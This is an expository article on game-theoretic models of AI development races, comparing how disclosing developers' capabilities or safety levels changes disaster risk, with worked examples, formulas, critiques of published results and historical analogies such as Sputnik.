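# Safety transparency and capability transparency in models of AI races

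## Capability, safety and information in a race model

An AI race is a competition in which several developers try to build a very powerful AI system first. Safety precautions take time and effort, so a developer that skips some of them can move faster. Researchers study this pressure with small mathematical models in which each developer chooses a level of caution, and these choices together determine who wins and how likely a disaster is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They were surprised to find that the risk of disaster can go up when developers learn how capable their rivals are.

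That result is about capability, but developers could also show one another how much care they are taking. Telling rivals how capable you are may make a race more dangerous. Whether telling them how careful you are makes it safer depends on what a rival can do with each kind of information, as a worked example illustrates.

### The parts of the model

Suppose two developers, A and B, are in a race. Each may be a team, a firm or a state. A developer's capability is how fast it could advance if it took no precautions. A's capability is 0.8 and B's is 0.6. Each developer also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins the race. If A chooses a safety level of 0.7 and B chooses 0.6, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0, so A wins.

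The safety level is also the probability that the winner's AI causes no disaster. A has won with a safety level of 0.7, so the chance of disaster is 30%. B's safety level does not affect that chance, because in this model only the winner's AI can do harm.

A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If the rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse a rival's safe success is than one's own. A developer with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. With e = 0.5 in the example, A can expect 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and B can expect 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

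B can do better by cutting its safety level from 0.6 to 0.45. Its score rises to 0.15, it overtakes A, and its expected payoff rises from 0.35 to 0.45, but the chance of disaster rises from 30% to 55%. Enmity makes the cut worthwhile. With e = 0, B would expect 0.7 from A's victory and only 0.45 from its own, so it would keep its safety level at 0.6.

The full model draws each of the two developers' capabilities at random, with every value between 0 and a ceiling µ equally likely. This ceiling, called the capability range, determines how much cutting corners can achieve. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a developer's score, while the average gap between the two developers is µ/3. At µ = 9 the average gap is 3, and a developer that far behind cannot catch up even by dropping every precaution. At µ = 0.6 the average gap is 0.2, and a modest cut in precautions closes it. The disaster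 risk is the probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that a higher µ lowers this risk whatever the developers know about each other.

### Nash equilibrium

If both developers know both capabilities, A can respond to B's cut by dropping from 0.7 to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.2 and puts it back in front. A then expects 0.6, compared with 0.225 if it had lost to B. B can respond by dropping to 0.39, and so on, with every cut benefiting the developer that makes it.

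A and B stop cutting safety when A's level reaches 0.4 and B's reaches 0.2. Both scores are then 0.4, and we assume that A wins ties. To overtake A, B would have to cut its safety level below 0.2. It would then expect less than 0.2 from winning, when it already expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from losing. A cannot raise its safety level either, because even the smallest increase would make B the winner.

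This resting point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Here, the developers' expected payoffs fell from 0.7 and 0.35 to 0.4 and 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubled from 30% to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues mention this kind of gradual cutting as one way real developers might reach an equilibrium, but they calculate the end point directly, without modelling the steps.

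An equilibrium is pure if each developer chooses one safety level, or one level for each capability it might turn out to have. It is mixed if a developer picks at random among several levels, as players do in the coin game matching pennies, where a predictable player loses.

### A fact and a choice

In this model, a developer's capability is fixed, so A's stays at 0.8 whatever A does during the race. Developers choose their safety levels, and this difference greatly affects what disclosure can do.

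Learning a rival's capability changes what a developer expects. If B thought A's capability was 1.5 and learns that it is 0.8, B revises its estimate of A's score and sets its own safety level accordingly. If B can also see A's safety level, B can respond to that choice, and A will anticipate the response before choosing. A may therefore choose a different safety level simply because B can see it, whereas being observed cannot change a capability that A has no power to alter.

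Game theorists distinguish incomplete information from imperfect information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), players with incomplete information are unsure about the structure of the game, such as who is playing and for what payoffs, while players with imperfect information are unsure which moves the others have made. A developer that doesn't know a rival's capability has incomplete information, and one that doesn't know a rival's safety level has imperfect information. In game theory, two developers choose simultaneously if neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own, even if one chose a year earlier. The 2013 model assumes simultaneous choices, so it describes any race in which developers can't see each other's safety levels until it is too late to react.

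Learning a rival's safety level often tells a developer nothing new. When everybody knows all the capabilities, B can use the arithmetic above to work out that A will choose a safety level of 0.4. When nobody knows any capability, not even its own, all developers are in the same position, and in the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues study they all choose the same level, which each of them can calculate. In either case, as long as the equilibrium is pure, an inspector who told B about A's safety level after B had fixed its own would only confirm what B expected.

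Showing the safety level matters in these cases only if B still has time to respond. A then has to ask what B will do if it sees 0.7, and what B will do if it sees 0.4. While safety was hidden A had no reason to ask, because B could not react to something it did not see. (Things are different when each developer knows its own capability and not its rival's. B then cannot predict A's exact level, and seeing it may also give B a clue to A's capability.)

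A visible safety level thus works as a commitment, which requires one developer to fix its choice first and the other to see that choice. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these two requirements and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. In a pure equilibrium, B already knows what A will do. If a fallible report indicates otherwise, B attributes the difference to an error in the report and sticks to its plan. A expects this, so it may as well choose as if B could not observe its choice.

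Bagwell's result holds only for pure equilibria. If it held generally, it would be bad news for safety disclosure, because safety audits are fallible. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, a reply to Bagwell, shows that the same game always has a mixed equilibrium too, which is close to the outcome under perfect observation when there is little noise. One theory of how players settle on an equilibrium selects this mixed one. A slightly unreliable audit can therefore still have most of the effect of a perfect one, though this is not guaranteed.

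There is support for more than one view of how a rival would respond to a safety level that it can see. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their effort between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports the paper's finding that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. A firm may also become less careful in response to a careless rival. Some AI companies' safety frameworks let the company weaken its own safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the example above, B responded to a careful A by overtaking it,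 which would give A a reason to be less careful in public.

### Four information cases

With capability either hidden or known, and safety either hidden or visible, there are four cases.

| | Safety hidden | Safety visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability hidden** | B has to guess A's score from the range of capabilities that A might have. | B sees how careful A is and can respond, but has to guess or infer how capable A is. |
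| **Capability known** | B can work out A's safety level by reasoning, but cannot respond to A's actual choice. | B sees both, and can calculate exactly how far it would have to cut to overtake A. |

"Capability hidden" covers two situations that Armstrong and colleagues treat separately. In the first, each developer knows only its own capability. In the second, developers do not know even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought the second was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because people had a clear idea of their resources and knowledge but very little idea of how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

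The 2013 model covers the left-hand column. The right-hand column, where safety is visible, needs an order of moves as well as a new assumption about who knows what, because one player has to choose a safety level first and another has to see that choice and respond.

### Safety levels, safety techniques and published research

Disclosing your safety level lets rivals see how much precaution you are actually taking. People often discuss this together with other kinds of openness, which work quite differently in a race model.

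Sharing a safety technique lets developers give up less speed for the same level of safety. If the technique halves that loss, each developer's score becomes capability minus s/2, whether or not developers can see each other's safety levels. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who extended the 2013 model, suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leading developer in races where a losing developer can also cause a disaster. Publishing research or code, by contrast, changes developers' capabilities. If A's publications raise B's capability from 0.6 to 0.7, the gap between them halves. The developers then stop cutting safety when A's level is 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 80% instead of 60%.

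Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, later assessed each form of openness separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He was most favourable to openness about safety techniques and risk analysis, which "seems unambiguously good" provided that it does not spill over too much into other forms of openness. Part of the reason is that developers get less objective feedback about safety than about capability, so they deceive themselves about it more easily and outside experts have more to correct.

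Bostrom sees both benefits and risks in openness about capabilities. It would help governments and the public prepare, but it might also intensify the race, even if it revealed nothing useful for building AI. He cites the 2013 model for the second point. He calls openness about goals, values and governance structures "generally welcome", because developers who expect to gain from a rival's success (those with low enmity, in the model's terms) have less reason to give up safety for speed.

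Bostrom worries most about openly sharing science and source code in the last stages of a race. A leading developer might need six more months to build and test the controls on an otherwise finished system. If everyone has the same algorithms, a developer that stops to do this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. Publishing early does less harm, since the information would probably have spread by the final stage anyway.

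None of these headings quite covers the safety level. A developer could publish every safety technique it knows and still not use most of them on its own system. Openness about plans and governance comes closer, because it would let outsiders check what a project intends to do. When Bostrom approves of openness about safety, he means sharing methods. That doesn't settle what happens when rivals in a race can see how much care each of them is taking.

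Warnings about dangerous capabilities show why the proviso about spillover is serious. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, starts from this episode and models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a hazard. The warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, because advanced projects find hazards more often. A rival that infers a lead worth chasing may speed up. Such a warning gives information about what a system can do but doesn't measure how careful its developer is, since two laboratories with the same alarming result could take very different precautions.

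Rivals may also not believe a warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two laboratories that each have private evidence of danger and must decide whether to share it and whether to undertake a costly safety project. Each may suspect the other of exaggerating the danger. Both also fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk threshold for acting so high that even compelling warnings don't lead them to coordinate.

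## Why knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster

Armstrong and colleagues solve their race model three times, changing only what the developers know about capability. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and a capability range of 1.5, the disaster risk is 25% if neither knows any capability, not even its own. The risk is 50% if each knows only its own capability, and just under 52% if both capabilities are public.

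All three cases use the rules of the worked example: the highest score wins, however small the lead, developers choose simultaneously, and only the winner's safety level counts. If luck can decide a close race, the order of these risks can change. Each developer also chooses only once, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms keep adjusting their speed. All developers have the same enmity, and they all know e, µ and the number of competitors, n.

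A developer that cuts its safety level slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes disaster slightly more likely. Winning at safety level s is worth s on average, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win is worth es. What a developer knows about capability affects how likely it thinks a small cut is to turn a loss into a win, and how likely it thinks it is to win without the cut.

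### Nobody knows any capability

Here all developers choose the same safety level, s. The most capable developer then has the highest score, and each of the n developers wins with probability 1/n.

If one developer cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, it now also beats a rival that is up to ε more capable. Wherever the strongest rival's capability lies between 0 and µ, the developer's own capability has an ε/µ chance of falling in the narrow band just below it. The cut therefore raises the developer's chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals there are, and the expected gain is es × ε/µ.

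The expected cost is ε/n. The developer would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

A safety level cannot exceed 1, so developers take full precautions whenever µ is at least en. Below that threshold, two developers each choose a level of µ/(2e). If e = 1, both choose 0.75 when µ = 1.5, which produces the 25% risk above, and both choose full safety when µ is 2 or more. As µ falls towards 0, so does the safety level.

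### Each developer knows only its own capability

A developer that knows its own capability, x, can choose a safety level, s(x), based on it. Armstrong and colleagues look for a rule that all developers follow and under which a more capable developer always has a higher score. (They point out that if extra capability lowered a developer's chance of winning, the developer would discard some of it.) A developer with capability x then wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which happens with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

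The expected cost of a small cut is ε times that probability. The gain is a little harder to work out. More capable developers take more precautions, so scores rise more slowly than capability does. If s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability, a cut of ε is enough to pass rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) more capable. The chance that the strongest rival lies in that band is

(n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/µⁿ⁻¹ × ε/(1 − s′(x)),

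and each loss that the cut turns into a win is worth es(x). Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling what they have in common leaves

e(n − 1)s(x)/(1 − s′(x)) = x.

A straight line solves this equation. Substituting s(x) = kx gives e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1) and

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. For two developers this is x/(1 + e). At e = 1, a developer's safety level is half its capability, and only developers with a capability of 2 or more take full precautions.

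The weakest developers cut safety the most. A developer with a capability near 0 almost never wins, so the extra danger it creates almost never materialises, but cutting safety may still put it ahead if the race is close. Somewhat stronger developers have to allow for rivals that reason this way, so they cut safety too, and so on up to the strongest. Even the strongest possible developer, with x = µ, chooses a safety level of µ/(en − e + 1). Because e is at most 1, this is never more than the µ/(en) it would have chosen without knowing its own capability. Learning their own capabilities therefore makes no developer more careful, and it makes the weaker ones less careful.

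### Everybody knows all the capabilities

When all capabilities are public, a small cut in safety either puts a developer in front or doesn't change who is ahead, rather than slightly improving its odds of winning. We can therefore find the equilibrium by asking when the developer that is behind would want to overtake the leader.

Let Δ be the front-runner's lead in capability, and suppose the front-runner chooses safety level s. To win, the laggard has to make up the whole lead by choosing a level below s − Δ. The most it can expect from winning is therefore just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays only if

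s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The laggard undercuts the front-runner's safety level when that level is above Δ/e, where Δ is the front-runner's lead and e is the enmity between the teams. At Δ/e, the laggard gains nothing by undercutting. In the earlier example, A led B by 0.2 and enmity was 0.5, so A stopped cutting safety at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

A front-runner with a safety level below Δ/e would give up safety without gaining anything, so it settles at Δ/e. It cannot go higher without falling behind, because in equilibrium the laggard matches its score, as B did. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the laggard's safety level as (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.2 in the example. At e = 1, the laggard takes no precautions and the front-runner's safety level equals its lead.

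If Δ is at least e, the front-runner can take full precautions and still win. Adding more developers doesn't change this rule, because anyone further back would have to cut precautions even more to win and has even less reason to try. Only the gap between the top two matters, but it shrinks as developers are added. With n developers, it averages µ/(n + 1).

### Disaster risk in the three cases

The disaster risk is the average of 1 − s over all possible races. When nobody knows any capability, every winner has the same s. When each developer knows only its own capability, the average is over the capability of the strongest developer. When all capabilities are public, it is over the gap between the top two.

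| What developers know | Disaster risk, n developers | Disaster risk, two developers |
|---|---|---|
| **No capability** | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 | 1 − µ/(2e) if µ < 2e; otherwise 0 |
| **Own capability only** | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ < 1 + e; otherwise (1 + e)²/(3µ²) |
| **All capabilities** | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) | 1 − µ/(3e) if µ < e; otherwise e/µ − e²/(3µ²) |

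Here are three numerical cases for two developers.

| Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | No capability known | Own capability only | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.519 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.148 | 0.296 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.778 | 0.667 |

Ignorance is safest in every row, and for all values of e, µ and n. Private knowledge cannot improve safety, because no developer becomes more careful by learning its own capability. Public knowledge cannot improve it either, because the front-runner's safety level is then at most Δ/e. The average gap is µ/(n + 1), so the average safety level is at most µ/(e(n + 1)). This is lower than the level developers choose in ignorance, µ/(en), unless µ is so large that ignorant developers are already fully safe.

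The developers themselves are worse off when they know more. Before they learn anything, each has the same chance of winning, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that each one's expected payoff is then proportional to the expected safety level. In the top row of the table, that payoff is 0.375 with no knowledge, 0.25 with private knowledge and 0.241 with public knowledge. Payoffs fall because every developer has the information and expects the others to use it. A developer that secretly learned a capability would be no worse off, because it could ignore the information, just as a person deciding alone can.

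### Weak winners and close rivals

Which races are dangerous depends on whether developers know each other's capabilities. If developers know only their own, only weak ones take risks. Since the most capable developer wins, the winner will have taken risks only if every developer in the race was weak. If all capabilities are public, the front-runner takes risks whenever a rival is close behind, even if both are strong.

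Suppose e = 1 and µ = 3, and the two developers have capabilities of 2.8 and 2.7. With private knowledge, both developers take full precautions because their capabilities are above 2, so there is no risk. With public knowledge, the front-runner sees that its lead is only 0.1, so its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Now suppose the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. With private knowledge, the winner's safety level is 0.45 and the chance of disaster is 55%. Public knowledge reduces that chance to 20%, because the front-runner knows it leads by 0.8.

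Public knowledge of capabilities is worse overall at these values because close races are both more common and more dangerous than races between two weak developers. In 4/9 of races, both capabilities are below 2, and the average risk is 33%. In 5/9 of races, the gap between the capabilities is less than 1, and the average risk is 53%.

The relative difference grows with µ. At µ = 6, the chance that both developers are below 2 is only 1/9, the square of the chance for one developer, but the chance of a gap below 1 is still about 31%. Doubling µ from 3 to 6 cuts the risk from 14.8% to 3.7% when knowledge is private, but only from 29.6% to 15.7% when it is public. With n developers and a large µ, the risk shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/µⁿ when knowledge is private and to 1/µ when it is public.

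This also explains why adding competitors can lower the risk when knowledge is private. More competitors raise the risk when knowledge is public, and also when there is no knowledge, unless µ is high enough to make ignorant developers fully safe anyway. With private knowledge, each developer cuts its safety further as competitors are added, but the strongest developer is less likely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two developers to five raises the risk under private knowledge from 56% to 72%. At µ = 5, it lowers that risk from 3% to 1.3%, while the risk under public knowledge rises from 9.7% to 21.9%. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend merging projects over splitting them, because splitting would help only in very specific situations and someone would have to make sure that the separated teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

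Emery-Xu and colleagues use the early space race as an example of the danger when a country learns it is a close second. Until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. The United States was in fact close behind, and it launched its own first satellite less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without prompting its rivals to build their own. Both cases fit the model's account of when rivals speed up, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because Emery-Xu and colleagues don't measure how much caution the Americans gave up after Sputnik.

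### The exception at low enmity

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, but the bottom row of the table contradicts this. There, with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 78%, when developers know only their own, to 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues note in the body of the paper that public information can be safer than private information when µ and e are both low. They left this exception out of the abstract and kept the same wording in the 2016 journal version, adding only a general caution that the results would have to hold in more realistic models. Later writers have tended to repeat the simpler claim. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite the model as showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress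 makes catastrophe more likely, without mentioning the exception. Bova and colleagues are more careful and say outright that public information can be safer.

The exception covers more ground than "low µ and low e" might suggest. According to the formulas for two developers, public knowledge is safer than private at every enmity below 1, provided that µ is small enough. At e = 0.9 it is safer up to a µ of about 1.44, at e = 0.5 up to 1.67, and at e = 0.1 up to about 4.07. Only at e = 1 does the exception disappear, and even there the two risks are equal until µ passes 1. (For e up to about 0.62, the crossing point is ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e). Emery-Xu and colleagues print this formula with a cube in place of the first square, which doesn't agree with the 2013 risk formulas.)

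The differences in risk can also be large. At e = 0.1 and µ = 1, the risk is zero with no knowledge, under 10% with public knowledge, and about 39% with private knowledge.

Enmity affects safety much more when capabilities are public than when they are private. When they are public, the front-runner's safety level is Δ/e, so halving e doubles it, up to the maximum of 1. A laggard that doesn't much mind losing gives up early, and the front-runner can see that it is far enough ahead to be careful. When capabilities are private, the safety level is x/(1 + e), and halving e from 0.5 to 0.25 raises it by only a fifth.

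Private knowledge weakens the effect of low enmity because scores bunch together. At e = 0.1 and µ = 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1 but scores range only from 0 to about 0.09, so a tiny cut in safety moves a developer past a large share of its possible rivals. The developer gains less from winning than it would at high enmity, but a small cut improves its odds much more, and it cannot see whether its rival is far behind or just ahead.

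Bova and colleagues show how much a change in enmity can affect a race when capabilities are public. They study a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The promise narrows the difference between winning and losing, so it works like a reduction in e. Suppose that A and B, from the earlier example, each pledge half of their winnings and value the donated half at 60% of what it would be worth if they kept it. Their effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and A's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.64. Even after the donation, A's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.51 and B's from 0.2 to 0.35.

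Low enmity doesn't require goodwill either, because e depends on how a rival's success compares with a disaster. Suppose a state values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −9. On the model's scale, where a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win 1, the rival's success is worth 0.9, so e is only 0.1. Roussel and colleagues, who model states deciding whether to race or pause, give the cost of disaster its own parameter, but in the 2013 model a greater fear of disaster lowers e. Hostile rivals who fear the technology enough can therefore be in the part of the model where knowing each other's capabilities is safer than knowing only their own.

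Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging developers to share information about capability when µ and e are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher, though they warn that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements require. It would be safer still if no developer knew any capability level, even its own, but that is hard to arrange. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a lower bound on what states know, since a real state is likely to have some idea of how to build the technology it is racing for. The realistic choice is usually between private and public knowledge, and which is safer depends on e and µ even when luck plays no part in the race.

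## When knowing rivals' capabilities lowers the risk

In the 2013 model, the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. This matters most when capabilities are public, because two closely matched developers then know that a tiny cut in precautions could decide the race. If luck also affects the outcome, a tiny cut should improve a developer's chances only a little. Several researchers have therefore asked whether publishing capabilities is as dangerous as Armstrong and colleagues found, and whether it might lower the risk.

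### The jump from losing to winning

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, attributes the pressure to cut safety to a sudden jump in payoffs. In its model, two players with equal resources each divide them between capability and safety, and whoever puts more into capability wins. A player just behind its rival can therefore go from certain defeat to certain victory by shifting slightly more to capability, which adds only a tiny risk of disaster. The post argues that the gain always outweighs this added risk.

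The post then assumes that the chance of winning rises smoothly with spending on capability. A player should now cut safety only if the relative fall in its safety level, divided by the relative rise in its chance of winning, is smaller than the relative loss it would suffer if its rival won. Suppose two developers each have a safety level of 0.7 and a 50% chance of winning, and e = 0.5. Losing is worth half as much as winning, so the relative loss is 0.5. Cutting the safety level by 1% is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than about 2%, to roughly 51%. No cut helps against a much more careful rival. For example, losing to a rival with a safety level of 0.9 is worth 0.45, which is more than a developer with a safety level of 0.4 can expect from winning.

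In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called this a more satisfying explanation of the 2013 result than the original one. He argued that anything that smooths out the jump should make developers safer, including not knowing rivals' capabilities. He thought such jumps mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody is sure who will win and a developer that comes second can still capture a lot of value. He concluded that it probably isn't a problem if developers learn somewhat more about each other.

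The jump cannot be the whole explanation. Private knowledge smooths it out too, yet in the 2013 model private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge when enmity is low. Shah's argument also implies only that publishing capabilities does less harm when luck matters, not that it makes a race safer.

### Adding luck to the model

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, make the same objection to the 2013 model. The finished version of their paper, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, replaces the winning rule with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns the gap between two scores into a chance of winning:

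A's chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score))).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, each developer has a 50% chance of winning whatever it does. If A's score is 0.1 higher than B's, A's chance is 62% at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the developer with the higher score is certain to win, and the model becomes the 2013 one. The two models are otherwise the same, with two developers in the race.

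Decisiveness depends on how well developers understand how to build the technology. Emery and colleagues suggest that an AI race would be more decisive if progress came from scaling up computing power with known algorithms, because the developer with more computing power could count on its lead. It would be less decisive if developers were still searching for the right algorithm, because a weaker team might find it first.

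The effect of luck on safety follows from the same comparison of gains and costs as before. If A's chance of winning is p, a small cut of ε in its safety level raises that chance by mp(1 − p)ε. Each loss that becomes a win is worth A's safety level minus (1 − e) times B's. The expected cost, as before, is ε times the chance of winning anyway, or pε. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

m(1 − p)(s_A − (1 − e)s_B) = 1,

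and B has a matching condition. If the developers have equal capabilities, p is 1/2 and both choose the same safety level, which is 2/(em), up to the usual maximum of 1. In the 2013 model, two equal developers who knew each other's capabilities would take no precautions at all. With e = 0.5 and m = 10, they choose a safety level of 0.4.

The next table applies these conditions to the earlier example, in which A's capability is 0.8, B's is 0.6, e is 0.5 and both capabilities are public.

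| Decisiveness (m) | A's safety level | B's safety level | A's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 65% | 0% |
| **5** | 0.89 | 0.78 | 60% | 15% |
| **10** | 0.53 | 0.41 | 69% | 51% |
| **20** | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 64% |
| **No luck** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 60% |

This race is much safer when luck plays a large part, because cutting corners then adds little to the chance of winning. A little luck makes the race slightly more dangerous than no luck at all, because at m = 20 B is still reckless and now wins one race in five. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations with public capabilities, where risk climbs steeply as m rises and luck matters less, then falls mildly once m passes about 20.

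### Far apart or neck and neck

When developers in this model publish their capabilities, those that turn out to be far apart compete less, while those that turn out to be close together cut safety to get ahead. With A's capability still at 0.8 and m = 10, the chance of disaster is 60% if B's capability is also 0.8, 51% if it is 0.6, and 29% if it is 0.4.

A wide capability gap mainly makes the front-runner more careful. A laggard with almost no chance of winning has little reason to be careful, because the danger it creates matters only if it wins. Its safety level approaches (1 − e) times the front-runner's, plus 1/m. With bitter rivals (e = 1) and m = 10, a hopeless laggard chooses 0.1, compared with 0.2 if the two were level. The wide gap still makes the race safer, mainly because the more careful developer is very likely to win.

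Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the three information cases by averaging over all possible capabilities. They report that no knowledge is always at least as safe as private knowledge, and that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private knowledge is the most dangerous case when m is below 6, and public knowledge is when m is above 6. They conclude in a plain-language summary that developers should probably reveal their capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. In the paper itself, they add that private knowledge is safer in the final stages, when the path is clear.

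The proposed explanation for the reversal is that developers react faster to luck when capabilities are public. The two scores are then nearly level, so even a little luck greatly reduces what the front-runner can gain by cutting safety, and both developers become more careful. When capabilities are private, a weak developer never learns that it has no real chance of winning, so it keeps taking risks.

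### Problems with the comparison

In a race without luck, the values in that illustration lie almost exactly where private and public knowledge of capabilities are equally dangerous. The 2013 formulas give a disaster risk of 0.4947 with private knowledge and 0.4948 with public knowledge. The illustration therefore can't show that public knowledge does much harm in such a race.

Their condition for races without luck has a misprint, a cube where there should be a square. At e = 0.5, this raises the threshold for µ from 1.67 to 2.42, above which public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge. The misprinted condition therefore wrongly implies that public knowledge lowers the risk at µ = 2, where the risk is 23% with public knowledge and 19% with private.

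A more serious problem affects the reversal itself. As µ approaches 0, the developers' capabilities become practically equal, so private and public knowledge should lead to the same safety level because there is nothing left to learn about the rival. In this limit, with e = 1 and m = 4, the results for no knowledge and public knowledge both give 0.5, but the published formula for private knowledge gives about 0.35. The formula seems to treat luck as extra capability that developers have before they choose their safety levels, whereas in the model luck affects the final scores.

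This error makes private knowledge look too dangerous. At µ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 5, the published formula gives a risk of about 40% with private knowledge, just above the 39% with public knowledge. Solving the private case numerically from the developers' payoffs gives only about 30%. Private knowledge is then clearly safer at a value of m where the paper has it as the more dangerous of the two. (At m = 2 both risks are small, but private knowledge is still safer.)

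Luck can even remove an advantage of public knowledge. In the earlier example with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk without luck was 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. At m = 10, the same numerical method gives about 50% for both. These are only a few combinations of values, and public knowledge may still be safer at others. But these results don't support the general claim that a less decisive race favours publishing capabilities. Shah's more modest point still holds, since luck makes races with public capabilities much safer unless there is very little of it.

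The finding that ignorance keeps the risk low holds up better. At µ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 5, the risk is only about 1% if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own.

That protection depends on a second assumption of the 2013 model, that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by giving the winner's safety level a weight of γ in overall safety and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. Each developer then bears less of the danger it creates. If nobody knows any developer's capability, the safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). With equal weights, the risk in the case just described rises from about 1% to about 46%. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, risk rises in all three information cases as the loser's weight grows.

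### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private capabilities and a small or large gap. In their two cases with a small gap, Sputnik, which was public, set off a race, while South Africa's secret nuclear bomb did not.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American and Soviet race to build intercontinental missiles as an example of a race in which the gap between rivals was large and their capabilities were private. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information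 about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

The case fits their model poorly. Khrushchev was bluffing, whereas the model assumes that developers have an accurate idea of how capable a rival might be. The United States also believed it was behind when it was ahead. If a large public gap slows a race, the discovery of the truth in 1961 should have slowed this one, but the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

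Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of a large capability gap that everyone can see. Most states know that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and they accept peaceful nuclear technology instead of racing. But these states chose whether to race at all, while every developer in the model is already racing and chooses only how careful to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest adding the option of staying out in future work. The states also have other good reasons for restraint, because the treaty offers technology to those that comply, and those that break out of it risk retaliation.

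South Africa is also a difficult case, because the superpowers had possessed nuclear weapons for decades and were not racing it to build the first one. Neither Sputnik nor any of the other cases includes a measure of how much caution was lost. The four cases show that real events can be described in the model's terms, but they don't test the model's explanation against others.

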